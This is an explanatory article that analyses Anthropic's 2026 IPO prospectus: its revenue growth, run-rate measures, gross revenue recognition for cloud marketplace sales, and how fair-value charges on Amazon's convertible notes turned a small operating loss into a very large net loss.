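# Anthropic's revenue growth and losses in its October 2026 IPO prospectus

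## Anthropic, its prospectus and how to read the accounts

Anthropic is a San Francisco company that develops the Claude family of AI models. Seven people founded it in 2021, and by the end of September 2026 it had about 5,300 employees. On 26 October 2026 it published the prospectus for its initial public offering (IPO), the first sale of its shares to the general public. The prospectus contained the first detailed accounts that outsiders had seen. In the first half of 2026 the company had revenue of $16.3 billion, about fourteen times as much as in the same period of 2025, and a net loss of $80.7 billion. An amendment a week later added results for the third quarter, when revenue was $17.0 billion. The net loss for the first nine months of the year was $104.0 billion.

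*Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) counts the half-year loss among the largest any company has recorded. Yet the operating loss for the same six months was only $0.7 billion. Both losses are correct under the same accounting rules, and the gap between them is the main difficulty in reading the prospectus.

### What Anthropic sells

Customers pay for Claude in two main ways. Some pay a fixed regular subscription fee for the chatbot and the coding tools. Others are businesses that connect their own software to one of the models and pay for the text that goes in and comes out, counted in tokens, which are fragments of text often shorter than a word. Revenue from this metered use is roughly the number of tokens multiplied by the price of each, so it can rise or fall within weeks without any customer signing or canceling a contract.

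Anthropic's revenue depends on prices as well as usage. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that price reductions on new model versions and contractual discounts took about $600 million off revenue between the second and third quarters of 2026. Revenue still rose by $5.4 billion because usage grew much faster than prices fell. In a short blog post, *Anthropic submits draft to go public*, Reece (2026) inferred from the role of token usage that Anthropic's revenue is probably less stable than that of an ordinary subscription software company. The inference is reasonable, but Reece offered no data on how customers behave.

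Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a type of Delaware company whose directors must weigh shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company's conduct affects. It gets no special accounting treatment for this status and reports under GAAP, the standard US accounting rules that filed financial statements must follow.

### The S-1 and its dates

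An S-1 is the registration statement that a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before it sells shares to the public. Most of it is the prospectus, the document that investors receive, which describes the company's business, risks, owners and finances. The company must disclose what a buyer would need to know, and investors can sue if the document contains a material falsehood or omission.

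This liability affects the text as well as the numbers. Anthropic's risk factors take up about 94 pages of a filing of more than 300, by Nolan's count, and include a warning that the company expects its losses to continue. Companies have good reason to write such warnings broadly, because it is harder to sue them over a risk they disclosed. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading by a writer on AI, describes S-1s in general as mostly repetitious boilerplate with some parts that matter. The warning about future losses is therefore weak evidence about Anthropic in particular, and the financial statements are much better evidence.

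Anthropic took five and a half months to go from a first draft to a listed share. On 1 June 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft S-1, which allows SEC staff to comment before competitors and investors can read it. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the first public version, followed on 26 October. Its financial statements ran to 30 June, and several items were still blank, including the price range, the number of shares on offer and the company's total commitments to buy computing capacity.

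Anthropic filed *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with the SEC on 2 November. The amendment replaced the half-year statements with statements for the nine months to 30 September and added the missing total for computing commitments, but not the share price or the number of shares. The SEC declared the registration effective on 18 November, which made the sale legal, and Anthropic (2026) set the price at $83 a share the same day. Trading began on Nasdaq on 19 November under the symbol ANT. Anthropic (2026) confirmed that the offering closed the next day.

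The October version did not include third-quarter results, and some commentators accused Anthropic of hiding a weak quarter. Mowshowitz thought this unrealistic because the quarter had ended only 26 days earlier, which is very little time to prepare full quarterly statements to the standard of an S-1. He expected the figures to arrive with the next amendment, and they did, seven days after the first filing. They showed that growth had slowed, but investors had them more than two weeks before anyone could buy shares in the offering.

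Other figures had reached the press before either filing, through leaked drafts and presentations to investors, and they do not quite match the filed ones. In June, *Anthropic confidentially files for IPO after raising $65 billion* (Fiegerman, 2026) gave expected second-quarter revenue as $10.9 billion, but the filed figure is $11.6 billion. In late October, Mowshowitz cited a Bloomberg report of $16.8 billion for the third quarter, and days later Anthropic filed $17.0 billion. Articles from before 2 November therefore need some care, even if they reported their sources accurately.

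### Reading down the income statement

An income statement covers a period, such as six months. It starts with the company's revenue for that period and subtracts costs in a fixed order. Each result includes more kinds of gains and costs than the one above it.

The top line is revenue, the value of what the company delivered to its customers during the period. Under GAAP, a company records a sale when it provides the service, regardless of when the customer pays. If a business paid $1.2 million in January for a year of access, the supplier would record $100,000 of revenue each month. If the business bought credits for metered use instead, the supplier would record revenue as the business used them. Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2026 was $16,286 million, according to the October filing as reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo,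 2026).

Run-rate revenue, which AI companies often quote, scales up sales from a recent short period to a full year. It is a projection and does not appear on the income statement. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue multiplied by four gives a run rate of $67.8 billion, while its revenue for the first nine months of the year was $33.2 billion. For a business growing this fast, a run rate is a better measure of current size than revenue over the last twelve months, but the projection holds only if customers keep spending at the same pace.

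Operating expenses are the costs of running the business, such as staff, research, sales and administration. For a company like Anthropic, the main one is compute, the chips and data-center capacity it uses to train and run its models. Anthropic's operating expenses for the half-year were $16,979 million, which is its revenue plus its reported operating loss of $693 million. Some of these expenses, such as the shares employees receive as part of their pay, use no cash.

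The operating result is revenue minus operating expenses. Anthropic made an operating loss of $693 million in the first half of 2026, compared with $2.1 billion a year earlier on far smaller sales. The six-month total hides a change from loss to profit. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter, so it must have lost $1,667 million in the first. Headlines about a profitable quarter and a loss-making half-year can therefore both be accurate.

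Gains and charges that do not come from running the business appear below the operating line, including interest, tax and changes in the estimated value of financial instruments. In the first half of 2026 these items came to a net charge of $80,055 million, most of it from a rise in the value of Anthropic's convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into the company's shares. Adding that charge to the operating loss gives a net loss of $80,748 million.

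Despite this net loss, Anthropic's operations brought in $3.9 billion more cash than they used over the same six months, as Nolan reported from the filing. The income statement combines payments already made with costs and estimates that may never lead to a payment, so a net loss of this kind doesn't measure money spent. Accountants keep a separate cash flow statement for this reason.

The prospectus also reports adjusted operating income, a measure Anthropic defines itself. *Anthropic’s quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO* (Deutscher, 2026) describes it as operating income without stock-based pay and charitable contributions. Only non-cash contributions are left out. On this basis the company made a profit of $1.6 billion in the first half, so the adjustment removes about $2.3 billion of costs. Leaving them out is defensible because they used no cash, and a large charitable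 charge in one quarter may not recur in the next. But stock-based pay is still an expense, since employees would presumably want more money without it, and each new share reduces the portion of the company that existing owners hold. The adjusted figure is useful for following Anthropic from one quarter to the next, but less useful for comparing it with a company that pays its staff mostly in cash.

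### Which figures have an audit behind them

In an audit, an independent accounting firm tests a company's accounts against the underlying records and signs an opinion on them. SEC rules require audited annual statements in an S-1, but a company may file unaudited interim statements for the months since its last year-end. Anthropic reports by calendar year, so its audited figures end at 31 December 2025.

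All the 2026 results are interim. For the nine months to September, Rijo quotes a note in the amendment that refers to "the unaudited interim consolidated financial statements". The half-year statements in the October version were also interim, and the nine-month statements that replaced them include the same six months. The net loss of $80.7 billion is therefore no more firmly audited than the $104.0 billion. Adjusted operating income and run-rate revenue are not part of the audited statements in any year, because GAAP does not define them.

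The SEC does not vouch for the numbers either. Its staff review a registration statement and can ask for changes, but the cover carries the standard notice that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus".

Unaudited accounts still have to follow GAAP, and the company is still liable for what it publishes in them, but no outside auditor has tested the judgments behind them. Some lines depend on judgment far more than others. Revenue is based mainly on usage metered by Anthropic and signed customer contracts, while the net loss depends mainly on an estimate of what the convertible notes were worth when the company's shares had no public market. If the audit of the full year 2026 leads to a revision, the net loss could change much more than revenue.

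### The headline figures

The table gives amounts in billions of US dollars, with losses as negative numbers. The half-year and third-quarter revenue and operating results come from Rijo's reports on the two filings. The net losses for the third quarter and the nine months come from ABC News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026), an Associated Press story. The remaining entries follow by addition or subtraction. The 2025 revenue figures cover the same months, which makes the comparison fair for a company whose sales change this much within a year.

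| Period of 2026 | Revenue | Revenue, same months of 2025 | Operating expenses | Operating result | Net result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First half (January to June) | 16.286 | 1.16 | 16.979 | −0.693 | −80.748 |
| Third quarter (July to September) | 16.956 | 1.382 | 17.523 | −0.567 | −23.3 |
| Nine months (January to September) | 33.242 | 2.54 | 34.502 | −1.260 | −104.0 |

Press reports differ from these figures in two places. Deutscher puts the third-quarter operating loss at $536 million, but Rijo and Nolan both put it at $567 million. The lower figure is probably a mistake, since Rijo follows the amended filing line by line and quotes its explanation of the loss. The other difference comes from rounding. Nolan describes first-half revenue as roughly 13.5 times that of a year earlier, based on dividing $16.3 billion by $1.2 billion. *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn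 in first-half revenue* (Rijo, 2026) gives the earlier revenue as $1.16 billion, which raises the multiple to fourteen.

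## Reported revenue from 2023 to September 2026

Anthropic made its first commercial sales in 2023 and had revenue of $41 million that year. Revenue rose to $386 million in 2024 and $4,585 million in 2025 (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*). It grew 9.4-fold in 2024 and 11.9-fold in 2025, although growth usually slows as companies get larger. Anthropic had another $33.2 billion of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, which was 87% of all its revenue from its first sale to the end of September.

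### The quarterly series

Annual totals hide most of the changes in revenue, because sales could double within three months. The October version of the S-1 contained six quarters of results, and the November amendment added a seventh. The newsletter article *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) puts revenue for an earlier quarter, the last of 2024, at $197 million, slightly more than half of that year's total.

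The first- and fourth-quarter figures for 2025 in the table below were calculated by subtraction. Revenue was $1,163 million in the first half and $787 million in the second quarter, which leaves $376 million for the first quarter. Subtracting first-half revenue and the third quarter's $1,382 million from the annual total leaves $2,040 million for the fourth quarter. Either result could be off by a million or two because of rounding.

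| Quarter | Revenue ($ million) | Growth on the year before | Growth on the previous quarter | Dollars added ($ million) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Q4 2024 | 197 | – | – | – |
| Q1 2025 | 376 (by subtraction) | – | 91% | 179 |
| Q2 2025 | 787 | – | 109% | 411 |
| Q3 2025 | 1,382 | – | 76% | 595 |
| Q4 2025 | 2,040 (by subtraction) | 936% | 48% | 658 |
| Q1 2026 | 4,731 | 1,158% | 132% | 2,691 |
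| Q2 2026 | 11,555 | 1,368% | 144% | 6,824 |
| Q3 2026 | 16,956 | 1,127% | 47% | 5,401 |

### Growth measured three ways

Headlines gave the year-over-year growth rate. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's revenue surged 1,127% year over year in Q3 2026* (2026) called the increase one of the fastest expansions any major AI lab had disclosed. Kitson (2026), in *Anthropic posts nearly $17bn in third-quarter revenue*, described the same growth as a twelvefold rise and noted that third-quarter revenue exceeded that of the entire first half.

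Year-over-year growth is slow to reflect a change of pace because it combines the growth of four successive quarters, and a weak quarter changes only one of them. In the third quarter of 2026, revenue grew to 1.47 times the previous quarter's level, compared with 1.76 times in the third quarter of 2025. Replacing the older figure with the newer one lowered the annual growth rate from 1,368% to 1,127%. If revenue kept growing at the third quarter's pace for a full year, it would reach 4.6 times its starting level, compared with twelve times over the past year.

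Quarter-on-quarter growth shows the change much more clearly, falling from 144% to 47%, as Nolan reported when the amendment came out. The lower rate is almost the same as the 48% of late 2025, so the third quarter could be a return to an earlier pace after an exceptional half-year. Wheatley (2026), in *Ahead of IPO, Anthropic reveals its revenue grew 45% sequentially to $16.8B*, attributes Anthropic's rise in 2026 to a series of new models and to businesses adopting Claude Code, its tool for writing software. If part of the growth from that adoption was a one-time gain, the first half of 2026 is a poor guide to normal growth.

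The dollar figures are stronger evidence of a slowdown than the percentages, because percentage growth falls when a company adds the same number of dollars to a larger base. If Anthropic had added as much revenue in the third quarter as in the second, growth would still have dropped from 144% to 59%. It actually added $5.4 billion, 21% less than the $6.8 billion it added in the second quarter. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) notes in *Anthropic, Amended* that no earlier quarter on record had added fewer dollars than the one before it.

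Cape Fear Advisors calculated revenue for the four quarters after September 2026 under two assumptions. If revenue keeps growing 47% a quarter, the total is $193.6 billion. If growth keeps slowing, it is $81.7 billion. The lower figure matches a growth rate that shrinks by the same proportion each quarter, from 47% to about 15%, then 5%, and almost zero after that. Neither total is a forecast, and one quarter of slower growth is too little evidence to choose between them.

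### From run-rate to recognized revenue

Anthropic's run-rate revenue is more recent than any quarterly total and gives some idea of what happened during the third quarter. To calculate it, the company multiplies its usage fees for the last 28 days by 13, which covers 364 days, and adds one month of subscription fees multiplied by 12 (Ehsan, 2026, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*). An extra $100 million of usage in the 28-day window therefore raises the run-rate by $1.3 billion, even if the customer never repeats it.

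Anthropic's run-rate passed $47 billion in May, according to *Anthropic revenue surges to over $11.5 billion in second quarter* (Lipschultz and Metz, 2026). Dividing that by 12 gives about $3.9 billion a month. This is close to the monthly average of recognized revenue for the second quarter, of which May is the middle month. Revenue for the quarter was $11,555 million, or $3.85 billion a month.

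The run-rate and reported revenue also agree for the third quarter. Wheatley links to a CNBC report that put the run-rate at $65 billion in July, and Ehsan calculates that it was about $71 billion on 30 September. The quarter's annualized revenue of $67.8 billion is about halfway between those figures. The run-rate has not overstated reported revenue, though it may still be a poor guide to future revenue.

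Based on the same numbers, growth within the quarter appears to have been much slower than 47%. At July's run-rate, Anthropic's revenue was about $5.4 billion a month. Three months at that level would have produced $16.25 billion, 41% more than the second quarter, so most of the reported increase came from growth that had happened by July. If revenue had instead risen steadily through the summer at 47% a quarter, the run-rate at the end of September would have been about $77 billion, not $71 billion.

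Henry Blodget had reached a similar conclusion before either filing was public. In *Anthropic’s growth just flattened (really)* (2026), he estimated monthly revenue from the leaked quarterly totals and found that Anthropic "barely grew from July to September." These estimates are uncertain because different monthly figures can add up to the same quarterly total. The run-rates suggest a rise of roughly 9% between July and the end of September, so his wording is a little strong, but he was right that growth had slowed.

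Growth then picked up. Anthropic's second amendment, dated 10 November, gave a run-rate of about $81 billion for 31 October. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) gives the same figure. That is 14% higher than Ehsan's estimate for September, one month earlier. Mowshowitz had predicted in late October that growth would probably recover in the fourth quarter, and this rise is the best evidence for his prediction.

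Even so, larger dollar gains might not restore the earlier percentage growth rates. An $81 billion run-rate is $6.75 billion a month. If revenue rose by another 14% in both November and December, the fourth quarter would total about $23.2 billion. That would be an increase of $6.3 billion, larger than the third quarter's, but the growth rate would be about 37%, compared with 47% in the third quarter. Matching 47% would take $24.9 billion in revenue.

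October may also be an unusual month. According to Ehsan, Anthropic warns in the filing that holidays can affect the run-rate, that no independent party has verified it, and that its growth will slow, possibly sharply.

### Explanations for the slowdown

Price cuts explain only a small part of the slowdown in revenue growth. Adding back the $600 million that lower prices and discounts took off revenue would raise third-quarter growth from 47% to 52%. The rest of the slowdown must come from slower growth in usage and subscriptions.

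Mowshowitz attributes the third-quarter figure mainly to competition and to Anthropic's own products. In his account, OpenAI's Astra model was impressive, while users disliked three successive versions of Opus, one of Anthropic's main model lines. Another Anthropic model, Fable, had problems with how customers' data was retained, which the company discusses in the S-1. He adds that Anthropic fell only about 4% in prediction markets on the third-quarter figure, because people already knew its models had been struggling. Mowshowitz is a close observer and his explanation fits the timing, but he doesn't measure how much spending moved to other suppliers.

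The run-rates reported for OpenAI give the competition argument some further support. Lipschultz and Metz put OpenAI's run-rate at more than $40 billion in mid-August, and Wheatley reports a *Financial Times* estimate of $50 billion in early October. These figures imply that OpenAI's run-rate grew by up to a quarter in under two months, while Anthropic's grew by about 9% between July and the end of September. The comparison is uncertain because the two OpenAI figures come from different news organizations, which may define run-rate differently, and because the *Financial Times* had just cut its estimate from about $68 billion after finding a miscalculation.

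Spending data from outside Anthropic suggest a different cause. SaaStr's *The Top 1% of AI Spenders Stalled in Q3* (2026) draws on an index from Ramp, a corporate card and expense software company, based on transactions at more than 85,000 US businesses. The index shows spending by the heaviest AI buyers peaking in July, when Anthropic's run-rate growth also slowed. If these buyers were holding back on AI in general, better models from Anthropic would not have fully reversed the slowdown.

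Ramp's data come from actual payments, so they are better evidence than opinions about model quality, but they cover only US businesses that use Ramp. A company's total AI spending can also stall while it shifts money between suppliers, so weak demand among heavy users and stronger competition could both have slowed Anthropic's growth during the same months.

The case for a seasonal effect is weaker. Mowshowitz mentions claims that customers use AI less in the third quarter, presumably because of summer holidays, and October's rebound fits those claims. But 2025 does not show the same pattern. Anthropic added more dollars of revenue in the third quarter of that year than in the second, and percentage growth kept falling in the fourth. This doesn't rule out a seasonal effect, because it is only one earlier year, when the company was less than a tenth of its present size.

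The growth rate is also somewhat uncertain. Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its revenue for the nine months came from customers who had violated its usage policy, according to Cape Fear Advisors. That is $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, and the company does not say how much of it fell in each quarter. If this revenue was spread in proportion to total revenue, growth from all other customers was still 47%. At the 6% midpoint, growth from other customers would be 77% if all of this revenue came in the second quarter and 29% if it all came in the third. A proportional spread is much more likely than either extreme, but a modest imbalance could still move the rate by several percentage points.

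### How well earlier reports matched the filing

The second-quarter forecast was the least accurate of the figures that leaked before the filing. Revenue was 6% above the projected $10.9 billion. Operating profit exceeded its forecast by a larger percentage. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026) gave Anthropic's projection as $559 million, and the company reported $974 million in the filing.

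There were signs in June that the $10.9 billion projection was low. May's run-rate of $47 billion implied almost $11.8 billion for a full quarter. The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO, potentially beating OpenAI to Wall Street* reported the projection alongside a run-rate that had already passed $50 billion.

Reports of completed quarters were much more accurate. In August, Lipschultz and Metz described documents for prospective investors that showed revenue of more than $11.5 billion for the second quarter of 2026, $4.73 billion for the first quarter and $787 million for the second quarter of 2025. All three figures agree with the filing. The $16.8 billion reported in October for the third quarter was less than 1% below the filed figure. Wheatley warned that the *Financial Times*' anonymous source had not said whether the number was gross or net of payments to resellers.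 It must have been gross, since the filed figure is gross and almost the same.

Anthropic stated in the October S-1 that third-quarter revenue was 86 times that of the fourth quarter of 2024. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, First Read*, noted that the missing third-quarter figure could be calculated from this ratio. Multiplying the fourth-quarter 2024 revenue of $197 million by 86 gives $16,942 million, though because both numbers were rounded, the true figure could have been between $16,800 million and $17,084 million. A week later Anthropic filed a figure of $16,956 million, $14 million above the central estimate.

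### Sales through cloud marketplaces

Amazon, Google and Microsoft resell Anthropic's Claude models through their cloud marketplaces and keep a share of what customers pay. Cape Fear Advisors found in the S-1 that Anthropic uses gross revenue recognition for these sales, so it counts the customer's full payment as revenue and the reseller's share as a cost. Under net recognition, it would count only the payment minus the reseller's share as revenue.

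Suppose a business pays $100 for Claude through a marketplace that keeps $20, and Anthropic spends $60 on running the model and everything else. The $20 and $60 are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.

| One $100 sale | Gross recognition | Net recognition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue | $100 | $80 |
| Reseller's share, counted as a cost | $20 | $0 |
| Other costs | $60 | $60 |
| Operating profit | $20 | $20 |
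| Profit as a share of revenue | 20% | 25% |

The choice changes neither the profit nor the cash. Gross recognition makes the company look larger and its profit margin thinner.

GAAP determines which figure a company must report, and the main test is whether the seller controls the service until the customer receives it. To judge this, accountants look at who is responsible to the customer for making the service work and who sets the price. If Anthropic controls the service, the marketplace is an agent that collects a commission, and Anthropic must report the full $100 as revenue. If the marketplace buys access from Anthropic and resells it as its own service, the marketplace is Anthropic's customer, and Anthropic's revenue is the $80 it receives.

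The best argument for the gross treatment is that it records similar sales in the same way. A customer who pays $100 to use a model gets the same product whether the order goes through Amazon or directly to Anthropic. Direct sales also have costs, such as salespeople and payment processing, and companies don't subtract those from revenue. Under net recognition, Anthropic's revenue would fall whenever a customer moved an order from Anthropic's website to a marketplace, even if the order stayed the same.

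Critics can reply that a commission differs from a salary because Anthropic never gets to use the money. Investors often value a fast-growing company at a multiple of its revenue, and using gross revenue means counting dollars that belong to Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Before the S-1 was public, Futurum Group argued that anyone assessing the IPO should start from net revenue. It also expected a large gap between the run-rate and the audited accounts. There was no such gap, because the accounts also report gross revenue, but the argument for looking at net revenue as well still holds.

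The gap between gross and net revenue depends on the share of Anthropic's sales made through marketplaces and the commission the marketplaces keep. If they handled half of all sales and kept 20%, net revenue would be 10% below gross revenue, and the third-quarter figure would be $15.3 billion instead of $17.0 billion. Both percentages are assumptions, and the gap would grow in proportion to either one.

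The accounting treatment affects growth rates much less. If the marketplace share and the commission stay the same, gross and net revenue grow at the same rate. Even if marketplaces' share of sales had risen from 40% to 50% between the second and third quarters, at a 20% commission, net revenue would have grown 44% instead of 47%. The accounting treatment therefore can't have produced the slowdown or the surge before it. Despite its criticism, Futurum Group called Anthropic's growth exceptional on a net basis.

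### Comparisons with OpenAI

The treatment matters most when comparing Anthropic with a competitor that may count revenue differently. OpenAI also sells models through Microsoft. If it records only its own share of those sales, a $100 purchase adds $100 to Anthropic's revenue but less to OpenAI's. Lipschultz and Metz warned in August that the two companies' run-rates "may not be calculated the same way."

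OpenAI had more revenue than Anthropic in 2025, whether Anthropic's revenue is counted gross or net. OpenAI's revenue was $13.07 billion, almost three times Anthropic's $4.6 billion, and counting Anthropic's revenue net would widen the gap. The OpenAI figure comes from a leaked audited statement that the writer Ed Zitron published and the *Financial Times* verified, according to an earlier installment of Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*.

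By the middle of 2026 Anthropic's run-rate revenue had apparently passed OpenAI's, but differences in accounting could explain the lead. Anthropic's run-rate was $47 billion in May, and OpenAI's was somewhat over $40 billion by August. If half of Anthropic's sales went through marketplaces that kept 30%, its net run-rate would have been about $40 billion, roughly the same as OpenAI's. The figures were also up to three months apart, which makes them harder to compare because both companies were growing quickly.

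Counting marketplace sales gross does not fully explain Anthropic's lead in the autumn. Its run-rate was about $71 billion at the end of September, compared with the corrected estimate of $50 billion for OpenAI. With half of Anthropic's sales going through marketplaces, the marketplaces would have to keep about 59% of every payment to account for the $21 billion difference, far more than a plausible commission. Unless the estimate for OpenAI is badly wrong again, Anthropic had become the larger company by revenue, though by less than the gross figures suggest if OpenAI reports its own marketplace sales net.

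## Why the net loss was $80.7 billion when the operating loss was $0.7 billion

Anthropic's operating loss accounted for less than 1% of its net loss in the first half of 2026. Most of the rest came from its convertible notes, whose value rises with the price of its shares. Investors valued the company far more highly in June than in January, so the notes became a much larger debt, and under GAAP the increase counted as a loss.

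### How a higher valuation produces a loss

According to the law firm Cleary Gottlieb (2025), a company that borrows through a convertible note pays less interest than on an ordinary loan and gives up less of the company than if it sold shares. The lender accepts the lower interest in return for a profit if the shares rise.

If the company and the lender fix the number of shares when they sign, the note gains value whenever the shares do. A note that converts into ten shares is worth about ten times the share price, however little the lender paid for it.

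A company usually records a loan at the amount it has yet to repay. Anthropic instead records its convertible notes at fair value, an estimate of what the debt would sell for today, and updates the estimate every quarter. When the estimate rises, Anthropic reports a larger debt on its balance sheet and a charge on its income statement, though no cash leaves the company.

The following example uses invented numbers. A company with 90 shares borrows $100 on a note that converts into 10 new shares, or $10 a share. A year later, the company has earned and spent nothing, but investors value the shares at $50 each. The lender then converts. In the table, equity is cash minus debt, or what remains for shareholders.

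| | Company borrows | Share price rises | Lender converts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share price | $10 | $50 | $50 |
| Cash | $100 | $100 | $100 |
| Debt (the note at fair value) | $100 | $500 | $0 |
| Equity | $0 | −$400 | $100 |
| Net loss | $0 | $400 | $0 |
| Number of shares | 90 | 90 | 100 |

The $400 loss is the increase in the lender's claim. The other owners' 90 shares also rose in value, from $900 to $4,500, but a company can't record a rise in the value of its own business as income. The income statement therefore shows the lender's $400 gain as a loss and omits the other owners' $3,600 gain.

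Conversion removes the $500 debt and adds $500 to equity, bringing total equity to $100, the cash the lender paid in. If the share price had fallen from $50 to $30 before the lender converted, the company would have reported a $200 gain. Under this kind of accounting, reported profit can move in the opposite direction from the performance of the business.

### From the operating loss to the net loss

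The table below shows the same steps for Anthropic in millions of dollars. Rijo gives the exact fair-value change for the first half, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) gives it for the third quarter. The line for other items is the remainder.

| 2026 | First half | Third quarter | Nine months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Operating result | −693 | −567 | −1,260 |
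| Change in fair value | −72,388 | −21,936 | −94,324 |
| Other items, net | −7,667 | −788 | −8,455 |
| Net result | −80,748 | −23,291 | −104,039 |

The fair-value change makes up 91% of the nine-month loss. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Shows $16.3 Billion First-Half Revenue, $80.7 Billion Loss* (2026) lists derivative liabilities and SAFEs, along with convertible notes, as the instruments it covers. Derivative liabilities are obligations whose size depends on something else, such as a share price. SAFEs, or simple agreements for future equity, are contracts in which an investor pays now for shares that the company will issue later. Anthropic attributed the first-half change mainly to the increase in its valuation.

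*Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) reports another $8.72 billion of non-cash charges on other financial instruments, taken from the cash flow statement for the first half. Adding these to the operating loss and the fair-value change gives $81.80 billion, about $1.05 billion more than the net loss. Anthropic must have had roughly that much other income, most likely interest on its cash. This estimate may not be exact, because a cash flow statement can group items differently from an income statement.

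In the third quarter, the other items came to a net charge of only $788 million. Anthropic began the quarter with far more cash than it held for most of the first half, so its interest income should have risen. Some charges on financial instruments probably continued and outweighed that interest.

Anthropic's net loss for 2025 was $41.965 billion, nine times its revenue. Operations can account for only a small part of it, since the operating loss for the first half of that year was $2.1 billion. The net loss for the third quarter of 2025 alone was $12.138 billion. The net loss for the first nine months of 2026 was 2.5 times the loss for all of 2025, but this increase does not indicate how the company's costs changed.

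OpenAI's net loss for 2025 was also much larger than its operating loss, although its operations lost far more than Anthropic's. OpenAI had an operating loss of $20.9 billion and a net loss of $60.4 billion, according to the leaked statement that Cape Fear Advisors used before Anthropic's filing. Cape Fear Advisors attributed the difference to rising values of convertible and preferred instruments.

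### Who held the notes

Amazon held all the convertible notes outstanding on 30 September 2026, according to *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). In a later article on the final prospectus, Cape Fear Advisors reported that the notes had $6.2 billion of principal, the amount Amazon originally lent, and converted into 1,840,444,962 shares. That is an average of about $3.37 a share. This price and those below are adjusted for a ten-for-one share split in September.

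The average combines two conversion prices, which Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026) gives as about $2.09 and $5.05 a share, depending on the year of the note. The totals match if about $2.2 billion of the principal converts at the lower price and $4.0 billion at the higher one. Amazon bought $8.0 billion of notes between 2023 and 2025, so about $1.8 billion had presumably already converted to preferred stock, a class of shares that private companies often sell to investors.

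The notes convert into Class N shares, which have the same economic rights as the Class A shares that Anthropic sold to the public but carry no votes. Class N shares generally become Class A shares when the holder sells them to an unrelated buyer. Conversion therefore gives Amazon a larger economic stake in Anthropic without more voting power.

Part of Google's stake also came from convertible notes, according to Technopolis News. Google had no notes left on 30 September, and in early June Fortune (2026) had already described Google's holding of about 14% as straight equity. If any of Google's notes converted during the first half, they may have contributed to the loss for that period. After June, the charge on notes must have come mainly from Amazon's notes.

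### The valuations behind the charges

Anthropic's valuation rose from $350 billion to $965 billion during the second quarter, according to 金融界's *谷歌(GOOGL.US)所持Anthropic股份估值飙升至1240亿美元 助推二季度利润首破千亿大关* (2026), a Chinese article on Alphabet's results. The higher figure comes from the funding round announced on 28 May and includes the $65 billion raised, so investors valued the company at $900 billion before their investment.

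By a rough calculation, this rise was large enough to produce most of the first-half charge. Investors in the round paid $58.90 a share, which made the shares behind Amazon's notes worth about $108 billion. At a valuation of $350 billion, and with no other change in the number of shares, they would have been worth about $42 billion. The increase is $66 billion, compared with a reported fair-value change of $72.4 billion. The reported figure also covers other instruments and any rise in value between January and March, which could explain the difference.

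The third-quarter loss depends much more on Anthropic's judgment than the first-half loss does, because no comparable funding round supports the third-quarter charge. Anthropic valued the notes at $130.5 billion, or $70.91 a share, on 30 September. Subtracting the quarter's entire fair-value change gives $108.6 billion, or $58.99 a share, at the end of June. That share price is almost exactly what investors had paid in the funding round. Anthropic appears to have based its June estimate on the funding-round price and then raised it by 20% over the summer, as the listing approached.

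Amazon valued the same notes at $146.2 billion on the same day. Using Amazon's figure would have raised Anthropic's nine-month net loss from $104.0 billion to $119.7 billion. The $15.7 billion difference is more than twelve times the operating loss for the period. Cape Fear Advisors expected some difference, partly because a borrower's estimate reflects its own creditworthiness, but found no explanation for one this large. The gap fairly indicates how uncertain the net loss was before Anthropic's shares had a market price.

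The initial offering price of $83 was above both estimates. Anthropic's September estimate may still have been right at the time, since the company and its prospects could have changed in seven weeks. An error in September would also matter less for the full year, because the total fair-value charge for 2026 depends on what the notes were worth at the start of the year, at conversion and at the end of December. A low September estimate would move part of the loss from the third quarter to the fourth.

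### Conversion at the IPO

At the IPO, the notes converted into only 292.8 million shares, about 16% of the shares they covered. Amazon's agreement allows conversion only while its stake stays at or below 12%, and Amazon chose not to waive this limit. The notes for the other 1,547.7 million shares became what the prospectus calls rollover notes, which remain debt.

Amazon owned 14.6% of Anthropic after the offering, which seems to break the 12% limit. The agreement probably counts not only outstanding shares but also those Anthropic has promised and not yet issued, such as shares it owes employees. Anthropic had 13.2 billion shares outstanding after the offering, and Amazon's 1.936 billion shares would be 12% of a total of about 16.1 billion.

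At the offering price, the converted notes were worth about $24.3 billion. Conversion moves that amount from debt to equity with no payment and no further gain or loss. The earlier charges stay in the accounts as accumulated losses, but the new equity offsets them, as in the invented example. Rollover notes worth about $128.5 billion at the same price remain debt.

That debt is less dangerous than it looks. Rollover notes can convert at the end of each quarter if there is room under the limit, and Amazon selling shares or Anthropic issuing more would create room. Anthropic must repay any notes that remain at maturity in cash, but a lender who takes repayment normally gets back the principal and any interest, not the market value of the shares. Amazon would be giving up shares worth $83 each for a few dollars each, and it can waive the limit if the limit prevents conversion.

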